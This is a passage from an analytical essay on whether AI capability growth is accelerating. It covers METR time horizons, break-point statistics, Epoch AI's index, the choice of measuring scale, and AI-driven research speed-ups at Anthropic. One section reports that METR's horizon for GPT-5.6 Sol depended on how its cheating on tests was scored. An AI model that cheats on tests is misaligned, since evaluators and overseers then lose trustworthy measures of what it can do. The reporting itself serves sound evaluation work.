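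On that definition, though, an infinite horizon might reflect how horizons are measured more than what AI can do. A reader of Kokotajlo's argument compared it to measuring chess programs by how long a grandmaster needs per move to beat them. That number would have risen steadily for years and then become infinite soon after Deep Blue, even though computers' play did not suddenly improve. Another reader pointed out that METR counts only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but very few mathematicians could have done it in any amount of time. An AI with a finite horizon of ten years might therefore already outperform almost everyone.

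The same reader noticed a gap in the argument from infinity. If general AI requires an infinite horizon, which steady growth never reaches, then either the trend speeds up or general AI never arrives. That gives no reason to expect any particular capability sooner. The argument about skills does, because according to that argument doublings become easier.

This idea has little support so far in the range METR can test. The reanalysis of METR's data found that each doubling of task length, measured in human time, added about the same difficulty. titotal also expects long tasks to be harder for language models in particular, because the internet has far more tutorials and worked examples for short ones.

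The AI Futures Project concedes that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence and says it relies more on the conceptual arguments. Lifland, who wrote that part of the response, expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks to months. His intuitive estimates of the difficulty of different steps implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, but 30% easier between weeks and years. He chose 8% for the group's next model. These figures apply to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grew more slowly, each doubling could need less of it and still take just as long.

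A METR researcher told Kokotajlo that he found the argument broadly convincing, but METR had left such a forecast out of its paper because it would depend heavily on priors. Nobody knew, for example, whether each doubling would take 10% or 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months at 10% and after 20 months at 20%. After one year, the two curves differ by 0.7 doublings, which is less than the standard error of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

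## When is a bend in a trend line a real change?

Most claims that AI progress has sped up describe one change of pace at a particular date, so the usual analysis fits two connected straight lines instead of a smooth curve. Two lines will fit almost any noisy series better than one. To judge whether the bend is real, we need to know how often noise around steady growth would produce an equally sharp bend, which depends on how the analyst chose the date.

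### Searching for the break date

The two-line model adds one term to the equation of a straight line:

y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as an ECI score or the logarithm of a time horizon, and τ is the break date. Before τ, the last term is zero and y grows at rate b. After τ, y grows at rate b + d, so d is the change in the growth rate.

If we fix τ before looking at the data, the test is standard. We divide the estimate of d by its standard error and square the result. When growth is steady, this statistic exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time.

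Analysts usually don't know τ in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one where the lines fit best. That date also has the largest test statistic, so the search makes a false positive more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time, even if the trend never changed. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the false positive rate rises less than the number of dates suggests, but the increase is still large.

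The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the thresholds for such a search in 1993, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate values. For one coefficient at the 5% level, the threshold for the test statistic is 3.79 if the date is fixed at the midpoint and 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the data. The estimated change therefore has to be 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9. At a date fixed beforehand, chance alone would produce a statistic of 8 or more about once in 200 times, but after a search, a statistic of 8 isn't significant even at the 5% level.

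These thresholds do not apply directly to a trend line, because they assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, and time has one. They do apply to growth rates measured at equal intervals if shocks are permanent, as in a random walk with drift. A slope break is then a change in the average growth rate.

The thresholds also assume a lot of data. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives an example using about 200 quarters of US economic data. The largest statistic was 27, which gave a p-value of 0.8% by Andrews's method. Hansen then generated artificial series without a break, keeping the original explanatory variables and the size of the original errors, and ran the same search on each. About 10.6% produced a statistic at least as large, so the apparent break was no longer significant. This kind of check is even more important for a series of only 17 record-setting AI models.

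The newest data are the hardest to test. Searches usually leave out the first and last 15% of the series, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. In a series of 17 models, that excludes the last two or three, the ones people most want to know about. For this case, Hansen describes another test, by Andrews, that compares the errors on the last few observations with those on every earlier run of the same length. But 17 models contain only 12 earlier runs of three. Even if the trend hadn't changed, the last three models would deviate from it more than any earlier run about one time in 13, or 8%.

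### Several breaks, or none

A trend may also have more than one break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews a method for finding several, which Bai and Perron introduced in 1998. For each possible number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. One test then compares having no breaks with having any number up to a limit, usually five, using thresholds that account for the extra searching. If the test detects a break, the analyst can check whether adding another significantly improves the fit, and repeat until it doesn't.

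A one-break test can easily miss a burst in which growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts this pattern for time horizons. Casini and Perron add that when a straight trend has two breaks, a one-break fit may not identify either of the true dates. But testing for more breaks takes more data. Five breaks would divide 17 models into six segments, with fewer than three models in each on average.

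A trend line can also bend without any change in the underlying growth rate if the effects of shocks last. Suppose the time horizon grows at an average of 3 doublings a year, and the lasting shocks in a year have a standard deviation of 1 doubling. Over three years, the growth rates in the first and second halves will typically differ by about 1.2 doublings a year, for example 2.4 and then 3.6. The second half will be faster by at least 1.2 doublings a year about one time in six, even if the analyst fixed the midpoint in advance. A regression that treats each model's deviation as independent would count every model in a run above the old line as separate evidence of a break.

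The opposite mistake is to take a trend with one break for a random walk. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that standard tests can make this mistake no matter how much data they use. Perron allowed for a drop in level after the 1929 crash and a flatter slope after the 1973 oil shock. With those breaks included, he could reject the random walk for 11 of 14 long-run economic series and for postwar US output.

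Perron chose his break dates from historical events, but he already knew how the economy had behaved around them. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1992) repeated the analysis with break dates estimated from the data and found less evidence against the random walk. The same objection applies to splitting an AI series at the arrival of reasoning models. That date has a good explanation, but people chose it after seeing how well those models scored.

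Statisticians have since developed tests for a change of slope that work with either kind of noise. One of them, according to Casini and Perron, combines a statistic calculated from the levels of a series with another calculated from its changes, and gives more weight to whichever suits the data. A few years of AI releases, though, provide little information for setting those weights.

### Epoch AI's simulated accelerations

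*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the most direct test of how well a two-line fit can detect a speed-up in AI. Epoch AI created artificial histories with a known pace of progress, then tried to recover that pace from benchmark scores alone.

In a typical simulation, 600 models were released at random dates over ten years. Their capability rose steadily at a pace based on the real rate of about 0.55 a year on the paper's scale, until the pace doubled at a set date, such as the start of 2027. Thirty benchmarks became harder at the original rate throughout. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation kept only scores between 5% and 95%, the range in which a benchmark can still distinguish between models.

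Epoch AI then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores, as it does for real models, and fitted two lines to the frontier, using a computer to choose the break date. It counted a detection if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold.

When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, even when the pace rose eightfold.

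The simulation probably made breaks too easy to detect. The appendix's example noise level is 0.05, or about one month of progress at 0.55 a year. Real models can be much further from the trend. GPT-4, for example, held the record for almost a year. The printed formula also adds noise only to models released before the break. That may be a misprint, but if the simulation used that formula, breaks were easier to detect than they would be in real data.

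In the real index, two to three months would also bring only one or two new records, since its thirteen record-setting reasoning models came out about 53 days apart on average. After three months at double the pace, the frontier would be 0.14 above the old line, the same as the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

When Epoch AI tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, the method still found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. The paper calls the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommends using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

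The high false alarm rate is unsurprising because the rule ignores how precisely the slopes are known. A ratio of 2 counts as a detection whether the second slope comes from three models or thirty. The rule can also miss real changes. If the pace has exactly doubled and the threshold is 2, an unbiased estimate will fall below it about half the time, even with plenty of data.

On the real data since 2023, the method found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just below its threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. The ratio fell to about 1.7 when Epoch AI included the sparser data from earlier years. However, Epoch AI's later analysis found decent evidence of an acceleration.

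### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change our minds. Let p be the probability we gave to an acceleration beforehand, h the chance that the method detects a real one, and f the false alarm rate. Then

probability of acceleration after an alarm = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Epoch AI reports how long detection took but not how many accelerations the method missed, so we have to assume a value for h. With h at 80%, an alarm has the following effect:

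| False alarm rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (an ordinary significance test) | 64% | 94% |
| 14% (Epoch AI's lowest) | 39% | 85% |
| 38% (Epoch AI's average) | 19% | 68% |
| 54% (Epoch AI's highest) | 14% | 60% |

At the average false alarm rate, someone who thought an acceleration unlikely should still think so after an alarm. If ten of a hundred cases involved a real acceleration, the method would detect eight of the ten and raise about 34 false alarms in the other ninety. Someone who gave an acceleration even odds before the alarm should put its probability at about two in three afterwards.

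The absence of an alarm is also evidence. It would lower a probability of 50% to 24%, and one of 10% to about 3%.

But this also shows why a hard threshold is a bad idea. If we apply it literally, the measured ratio of 1.95 doesn't trigger an alarm, so the probability of a real acceleration falls from 50% to 24%. A ratio of 2.01 would have raised it to 68%, even though the two ratios are practically the same. An analyst would do better to ask how often steady growth and doubled growth each produce a ratio near 1.95.

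### Orban's jolts

Orban's *Jolting Technologies* proposes a different way to detect acceleration and reports much lower error rates. The detector smooths a series, estimates its derivatives and looks for jolts, which are periods when the third derivative is positive. It combines several rules about the shape and duration of the peak. On simulated data, it detected 95% of jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarm rates of 5% and 15%.

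The trouble is the criterion, because ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative. Orban also defines a "jolt magnitude" J = C'''/C, but for e^(kt) this equals k³, which is positive too. A second version, which is free of units, is more useful:

J_N = C'''·C / (C'·C'')

For an ordinary exponential, J_N is exactly 1. The table gives its value for some of the curves from the first section.

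| Curve | Third derivative | J_N | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | Positive | 1/3 | Falls |
| t·e^(kt) | Positive | Below 1 | Falls |
| e^(kt) | Positive | 1 | Constant |
| e^(at²) | Positive | Above 1 | Rises |
| 1/(T − t) | Positive | 3 | Rises |

The third derivative is positive in every row. Comparing J_N with 1 would have sorted these five curves correctly, but it would missort some others, because J_N can exceed 1 when a growth rate falls quickly and then levels off. The criterion should have been a rising growth rate, which is also easier to estimate because it needs only second derivatives. If each measurement has a random error of σ, the second difference of evenly spaced points has an error of 2.4σ, and the third difference has an error of 4.5σ.

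A third derivative is especially misleading for raw benchmark scores. If a score s follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−t)), its third derivative is s(1 − s)(1 − 6s + 6s²). This is positive when the score is below 21% or above 79%, and above 79% the curve is flattening. The test could therefore detect a jolt because a benchmark was nearly solved. Orban proposes leaving out the period when a benchmark saturates, which would avoid the problem above 79% but not below 21%.

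The reported error rates don't show how the detector would perform on real AI progress, where the data might be a few dozen irregularly spaced models. Orban's simulations compare jolting curves with exponential and logistic ones, and the paper describes detecting a jolt in exponential data as an error. But the paper defines a jolt as a positive third derivative, which exponential growth also has. If the detector ignores exponentials, it must be responding to something else, perhaps the particular peaks in the artificial data.

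Orban acknowledges most of this, noting that suitable long-run data do not yet exist. Orban concludes only that detection is feasible in simulations, calls testing on real data essential, and suggests that researchers register their smoothing settings in advance so that they can't pick the ones that make a jolt appear. However, Orban also claims in the discussion section that "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis, although the paper contains no analysis of real measurements.

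### How a series of records misleads

Even a good test can go wrong on AI data, because a frontier series contains only models that set a record at release. An overestimated model is more likely to set a record than an underestimated one, and it makes the next record harder to set.

Suppose true capability rises by a steady 12 points a year and a new model comes out every three months. The first model's true level is 100, but it scores 106 because of measurement error. The next two models score 103 and 106, so neither beats it. The fourth scores 109 and sets a record nine months after the first, and every later model sets a new one. The record rises at 4 points a year for nine months and at 12 points a year afterwards, which looks like a threefold acceleration. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4 at the start of Epoch AI's series.

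Testing more models also raises the record score. If ten equally capable models come out in a year, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors above their true level on average. With forty, it will be about 2.2. If the standard error is 2 ECI points, the difference is 1.2 points, or about a month of progress at the recent pace. This bias is small, and it looks like a speed-up only if the number of models starts growing faster.

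Release dates cause a different problem, because a company may publish a model well after it could first have done so. If companies usually waited six months before releasing a finished model, and competition shortened the wait to three months over a year, the public would see 15 months of progress in 12 months. That is a 25% speed-up, though research would have gone no faster. Growth would return to its old rate once the delay stopped shrinking, so an analyst who looked too early could mistake the speed-up for a lasting slope break.

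People also tend to test for acceleration whenever a strong model comes out. For a simple average, checking ten times as data accumulate raises a 5% false alarm rate to about 19%, even though each check includes all the earlier data. Repeated searches for a break date also raise the false alarm rate, in addition to the problem that Andrews corrected. Trying different start years or benchmarks creates more chances for a false alarm, and analysts rarely report how many versions they tried when they publish.

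Finally, the frontier can bend upwards because one lab overtakes another, even if neither has sped up. Suppose that one lab's best score is 100 and rises by 10 points a year, while a second lab's is 95 and rises by 20. The second lab takes the lead after six months, and the record then rises twice as fast. If every lab improves at its own constant rate, the best score across all of them can bend upwards but never downwards, because a lab can only overtake the leader by improving faster.

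The leader in AI can easily change. In the Rosetta data, Epoch AI found that the top ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 of each other, or less than five months of progress. A bend caused by a change of leader is a real change for someone forecasting the best available model, but it is not evidence that research has sped up at any company. Only a series of that company's own models could show that.

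## Can the measuring scale create or hide an acceleration?

A bend in a trend can pass every statistical test and still come from the choice of vertical axis. Suppose the best model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly in one year, and 80%, 92% and 98% in the next three. We can report these results as the percentage of correct answers or as the average number of questions per mistake.

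| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 80% | 92% | 98% | 20, 12 and 6 points |
| Questions per mistake | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | × 2, × 2.5, × 4 |

Progress across the four models slows when we measure it by score, but the number of questions per mistake grows faster than exponentially. If we number the models from 1 to 4 and use those numbers as the scale, progress is steady.

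This works for any series that keeps rising. Let y be the original measure and g any relabelling that keeps the models in the same order. Differentiating twice gives

(g(y))'' = g'(y)·y'' + g''(y)·(y')²

If y rises at a constant rate, y'' is zero, so any bend in the rescaled trend g(y) comes from g alone, and we can choose a g that bends it either way. Curvature is therefore meaningful only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts. In that case g can change only the zero and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so g'' is zero and an acceleration on one scale is also an acceleration on the other. Percentage growth is meaningful only if the scale also has a true zero, which Celsius and the ECI lack.

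Operations and inflation-adjusted dollars meet both conditions. Benchmark percentages do too, if we only want to know how many questions a model answered. But people usually want to know how capable the model is, and nothing ensures that each question represents the same amount of capability.

Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath as an example. The benchmark has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more are solved. That could reflect a general gain in mathematical ability, or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons because hours are a natural unit.

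### Is there any good scale for capability?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, rejects time horizons and the ECI as well. Getting from a measurement to a claim about capability takes two steps, first from the number to the thing it measures and then from that to what we care about. These steps can be imprecise if we only want a ranking. If I get six answers right on a mathematics test and you get four, I am probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean I am 50% better. The value of a gain also depends on its use. An autopilot is useless until it almost never fails, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would be transformative.

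Epoch AI's logistic curve determines how many ECI points separate a score of 50% from one of 88%. Other curves fit about as well. Lewis cites a comparison from Epoch AI's paper in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. He considers the choice of curve a minor problem because the models' ranks alone have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores.

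His larger worry is that Epoch AI assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which can only be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. The assumption matters for the 2024 break because many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The index may have shifted towards the tasks reasoning models do best just as those models arrived.

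METR's task set has a similar division between two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the project from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks. If this happened, the breaks in the ECI and the time horizon could both come from how the tests are put together. The WeirdML benchmark is a single test with no such division, and it showed no break, which fits this explanation.

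The argument is weaker for time horizons than for raw scores, because the horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, not on how steeply it falls. METR also found that leaving out the very short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%, or about 0.15 doublings. This finding doesn't fully rebut the argument, because without those tasks METR can hardly measure the early models that determine the slope before 2024.

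Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks really were sharper and Epoch AI's model corrected for this properly. Older benchmarks may also look blunt only because most of the models in the data score near the maximum on them. A reader suggested refitting the index with other curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain in the first test and shrink only a little in the second.

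Other replies question whether AI is a special case. One commenter pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, yet engineers use thermometers because the readings predict things they care about. By that standard, the ECI needs to be useful for prediction, but its points need not be equal in any deeper sense. A commenter on Vaintrob's post asked for a case in which a warped scale had produced a straight line for years and then failed as a forecast. This is a reasonable challenge. A sudden bend in a line that has long been straight shows that something changed, though it may have been the tests.

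Some evidence contradicts Epoch AI's stronger claim that equal gains in ECI points are equally impressive. Epoch AI estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later step less impressive. Epoch AI suggested that the many releases in between had made GPT-5 less surprising, or that sparse data had distorted the older scores.

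Lewis also objects to treating hours as units of capability. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so one version update added more minutes than the whole previous history of AI. This happens whenever an exponentially growing quantity more than doubles in one step. Lewis proposes that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, which would make the logarithm of the horizon the better scale. This changes little for our question, because the test for acceleration already uses the logarithm, and the bend in 2024 would still be there.

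### Errors that bend the time horizon

On a logarithmic scale, an error of the same percentage at every task length moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but a percentage error that grows with task length changes the slope.

METR listed many errors of both kinds in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would raise its average human times by about 25%. Top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR hired. Time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. None of these differences would create or hide an acceleration if they stayed constant.

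The human times for long tasks are a bigger problem because most of them are only estimates. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but its eight-hour tasks really take four hours. A model series that went from one to the other in a year would seem to have doubled its time horizon three times when it had doubled it only twice, so its growth rate would look 50% too high. If the eight-hour tasks really took 16 hours, the error would hide a quarter of the growth. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so an error of one doubling hardly affects the long-run trend. It matters much more for a claim about the last year, and METR warns in its note that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

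Errors in METR's task-time estimates probably exaggerate recent growth. In March 2026, METR judged that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. With that much noise, the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but hardly changed those of most earlier models. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

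The mistake that METR fixed that month had also made growth look too fast. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, so the fitted success rates fell too slowly as tasks got longer. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones.

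The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

| How METR calculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Result | Doublings below the standard result |
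|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | 0.4 |
| Correction for noisy task times | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Unpublished tasks and correction for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

The total gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the standard method is 1.3 doublings. All the results in the table fall within METR's original confidence interval for Opus 4.6. But most of the reasonable changes METR tried lower recent horizons, which is a reason to doubt a recent speed-up beyond the ordinary uncertainty of the estimates.

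The result for unpublished tasks also shows how much a few tasks can matter. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published RE-Bench tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of task. Similarly, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Having so few tasks could exaggerate or hide an acceleration, depending on whether the next model happens to be good at them.

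The choice of success rate can affect the trend too. If models become more consistent on tasks they can usually do, the 80% horizon will grow faster than the 50% horizon. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. Better results on very hard tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80% horizon. Nobody knows whether growth has sped up for work that demands 99% reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

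### One model with three horizons

In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) reported three values:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

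The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure can understate progress if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overstates progress. If newer models cheat more often, the error grows over time even under a consistent rule.

METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged the model partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for assessing one model's risks, but a judgment based on the trend can't also be evidence of whether the trend has changed.

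### Measuring against people instead of a fixed success rate

People also fail at some long tasks, so a forum post proposes comparing AI models with METR's human participants. A model's horizon would then be the task length up to which it is more reliable than those participants. The post reports that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. It also reports that a hyperbola fits the new horizon better than an exponential does.

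The formula explains why. Let d be the length of a task in minutes, and suppose that the success rate is σ(α + β log₂ d), where β is negative because longer tasks are harder. If α_h and β_h are the values for humans, the two success rates are equal when

log₂ d = (α − α_h) / (β_h − β)

For GPT-5, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58, while the human values are 2.55 and −0.39. This gives a horizon of roughly four and a half hours. As β approaches the human value, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity.

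Steady improvement alone can make the horizon shoot up like this. If β rose by 0.05 with each new model and nothing else changed, the horizon would go from under five hours to 36 hours, then 106 days, then about 880,000 years. It grows this quickly because calculating it involves dividing by a shrinking difference. This growth shows that AI is about to overtake a particular group of people on this test, but it doesn't show that AI is improving any faster.

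Real results soon showed how unstable the measure is. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The author warned against taking the second figure literally, because it depends on a tiny difference between two slopes. If that difference were twice as large, the horizon in minutes would fall to its square root, or about 15 months. METR later found that its fitting mistake had made models' curves too shallow, and this measure is most sensitive to errors in slope.

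The human results are also a weak standard, because METR doubts that its participants had enough incentive to succeed. According to the fitted curve, they would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could complete half, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. One reader also objected that the ratio between models' 80% and 50% horizons, which depends on β, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author agreed that the trend was noisy and that the statistical case for a hyperbola depended on the choice of models.

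### Saturation, targeted training and inference spending

Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which conceals acceleration on any single benchmark. When testers add harder tests to avoid this, an error in linking the old and new scales can make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

Training aimed at tested skills exaggerates acceleration if developers do more of it each year, even if they never see the test questions. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, so METR thinks it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how models perform in real work. A constant overestimate would not change the growth rate. But if reinforcement learning on similar tasks expanded quickly from 2024, scores on those tasks would accelerate more than ability elsewhere.

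Spending more on compute for each answer can also exaggerate acceleration. If a company lets the same model make ten attempts and pick the best, the score may rise although the model hasn't improved. The customer gets a better answer but pays more for it. Conversely, a tester who keeps an old spending limit while customers pay for much more compute will miss part of the gain. Scores at several fixed costs per task would help distinguish improvements in the model from increases in spending.

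### What survives a change of scale

Relabelling the axis can't change the order of the models, but a change in scoring rules can. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked below it if cheating counted as failure and above it if cheating counted as success.

The date on which a model first passes a given test doesn't depend on the scale either. If forecasters expected a result in 2030 and it came in 2026, their forecast was four years too late. A list of such dates is less useful for detecting acceleration, because milestones that arrive every six months instead of every year show faster progress only if the steps between them are equally large, and comparing the steps again depends on the scale.

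Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because people care about revenue directly. But a trend measured in dollars won't necessarily last. One commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue, at its current growth rate, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Agreement between measures is good evidence if the measures are unrelated. Vaintrob warns that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent observations. The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon about 2024 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

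Comparing companies could help distinguish a real acceleration from one created by the scale where comparing benchmarks doesn't. If the scale creates the acceleration, each company's progress should appear to speed up at the same score, which the companies will reach on different dates. If the whole industry has sped up, the companies' trends should bend around the same date but at different scores, provided that all the models took the same tests.

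## Is AI speeding up its own development?

If a lab's own models help to build better ones, the lab should speed up before outsiders notice, because its researchers get each new model before customers do. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, reports such a speed-up and attributes most of it to AI. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but most of the evidence that AI caused it is secret. There is little evidence about what happens next, though some readers concluded that the speed-up will now be self-reinforcing.

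### How feedback changes a growth rate

The simplest model of AI that improves itself is

dA/dt = c·A^p

In the equation dA/dt = c·A^p, A is how good AI systems are at AI research, c is a constant, and p sets how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate is c, so A would grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time even though AI would be building AI. The growth rate rises with A only when p is above 1.

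Take p = 1.5, start A at 1, and let c be 0.69 a year, so that growth begins at a pace of one doubling a year. The solution is

A = 1 / (1 − t/T)², with T = 2/c ≈ 2.9 years

The first doubling takes ten months instead of twelve because growth speeds up. Each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the next three take about 7, 5 and 3.6 months. After two years A is 10.6, compared with 4 under steady growth. It becomes infinite less than eleven months later.

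In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first takes 12 months.

| p | Next three doublings | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17, 24 and 34 months | Never |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Never |
| 1.15 | 10.8, 9.7 and 8.8 months | About ten years |
| 1.5 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | 41 months |
| 2 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 24 months |

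The row for 1.15 nearly matches the assumption, behind the *AI 2027* forecasts, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If p exceeds 1 by any amount, this equation reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord warns against treating all superexponential growth as hyperbolic, because other kinds of feedback produce it without reaching infinity on a finite date. A growth rate proportional to the number of doublings so far gives a double exponential, and one proportional to the square root of that number gives a log-quadratic curve.

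Economists break p into parts by treating research as a kind of production:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the effort gives less than double the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the lab can hire. If AI takes over the research and R grows in proportion to A, then p = λ + φ.

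With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.4, p is 1.2 and growth runs away. But research also needs chips for experiments. If effort depends equally on labor and experiments, and the supply of those chips stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A. That lowers p to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, so growth no longer runs away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and co-authors, models this loop. METR describes the paper's question as whether feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

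A loop with p below 1 can still speed up progress considerably if chips and other outside inputs keep growing. Suppose dA/dt = X·A^p, where X is those inputs and grows at rate n. In the long run, A then grows at rate n/(1−p), which is n without feedback (p = 0) and 2n at p = 0.5. AI assistance could therefore permanently double a lab's growth rate without causing further acceleration.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

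METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages thezvi quotes from their report, they could examine information including benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

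METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret the data.

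Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent anyone outside the two organizations from checking the main argument about causes.

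METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is more open. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. McCandlish says the study of acceleration began well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

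Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Both investors and people who want a slowdown might welcome a finding of fast progress. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

### How much faster Anthropic became

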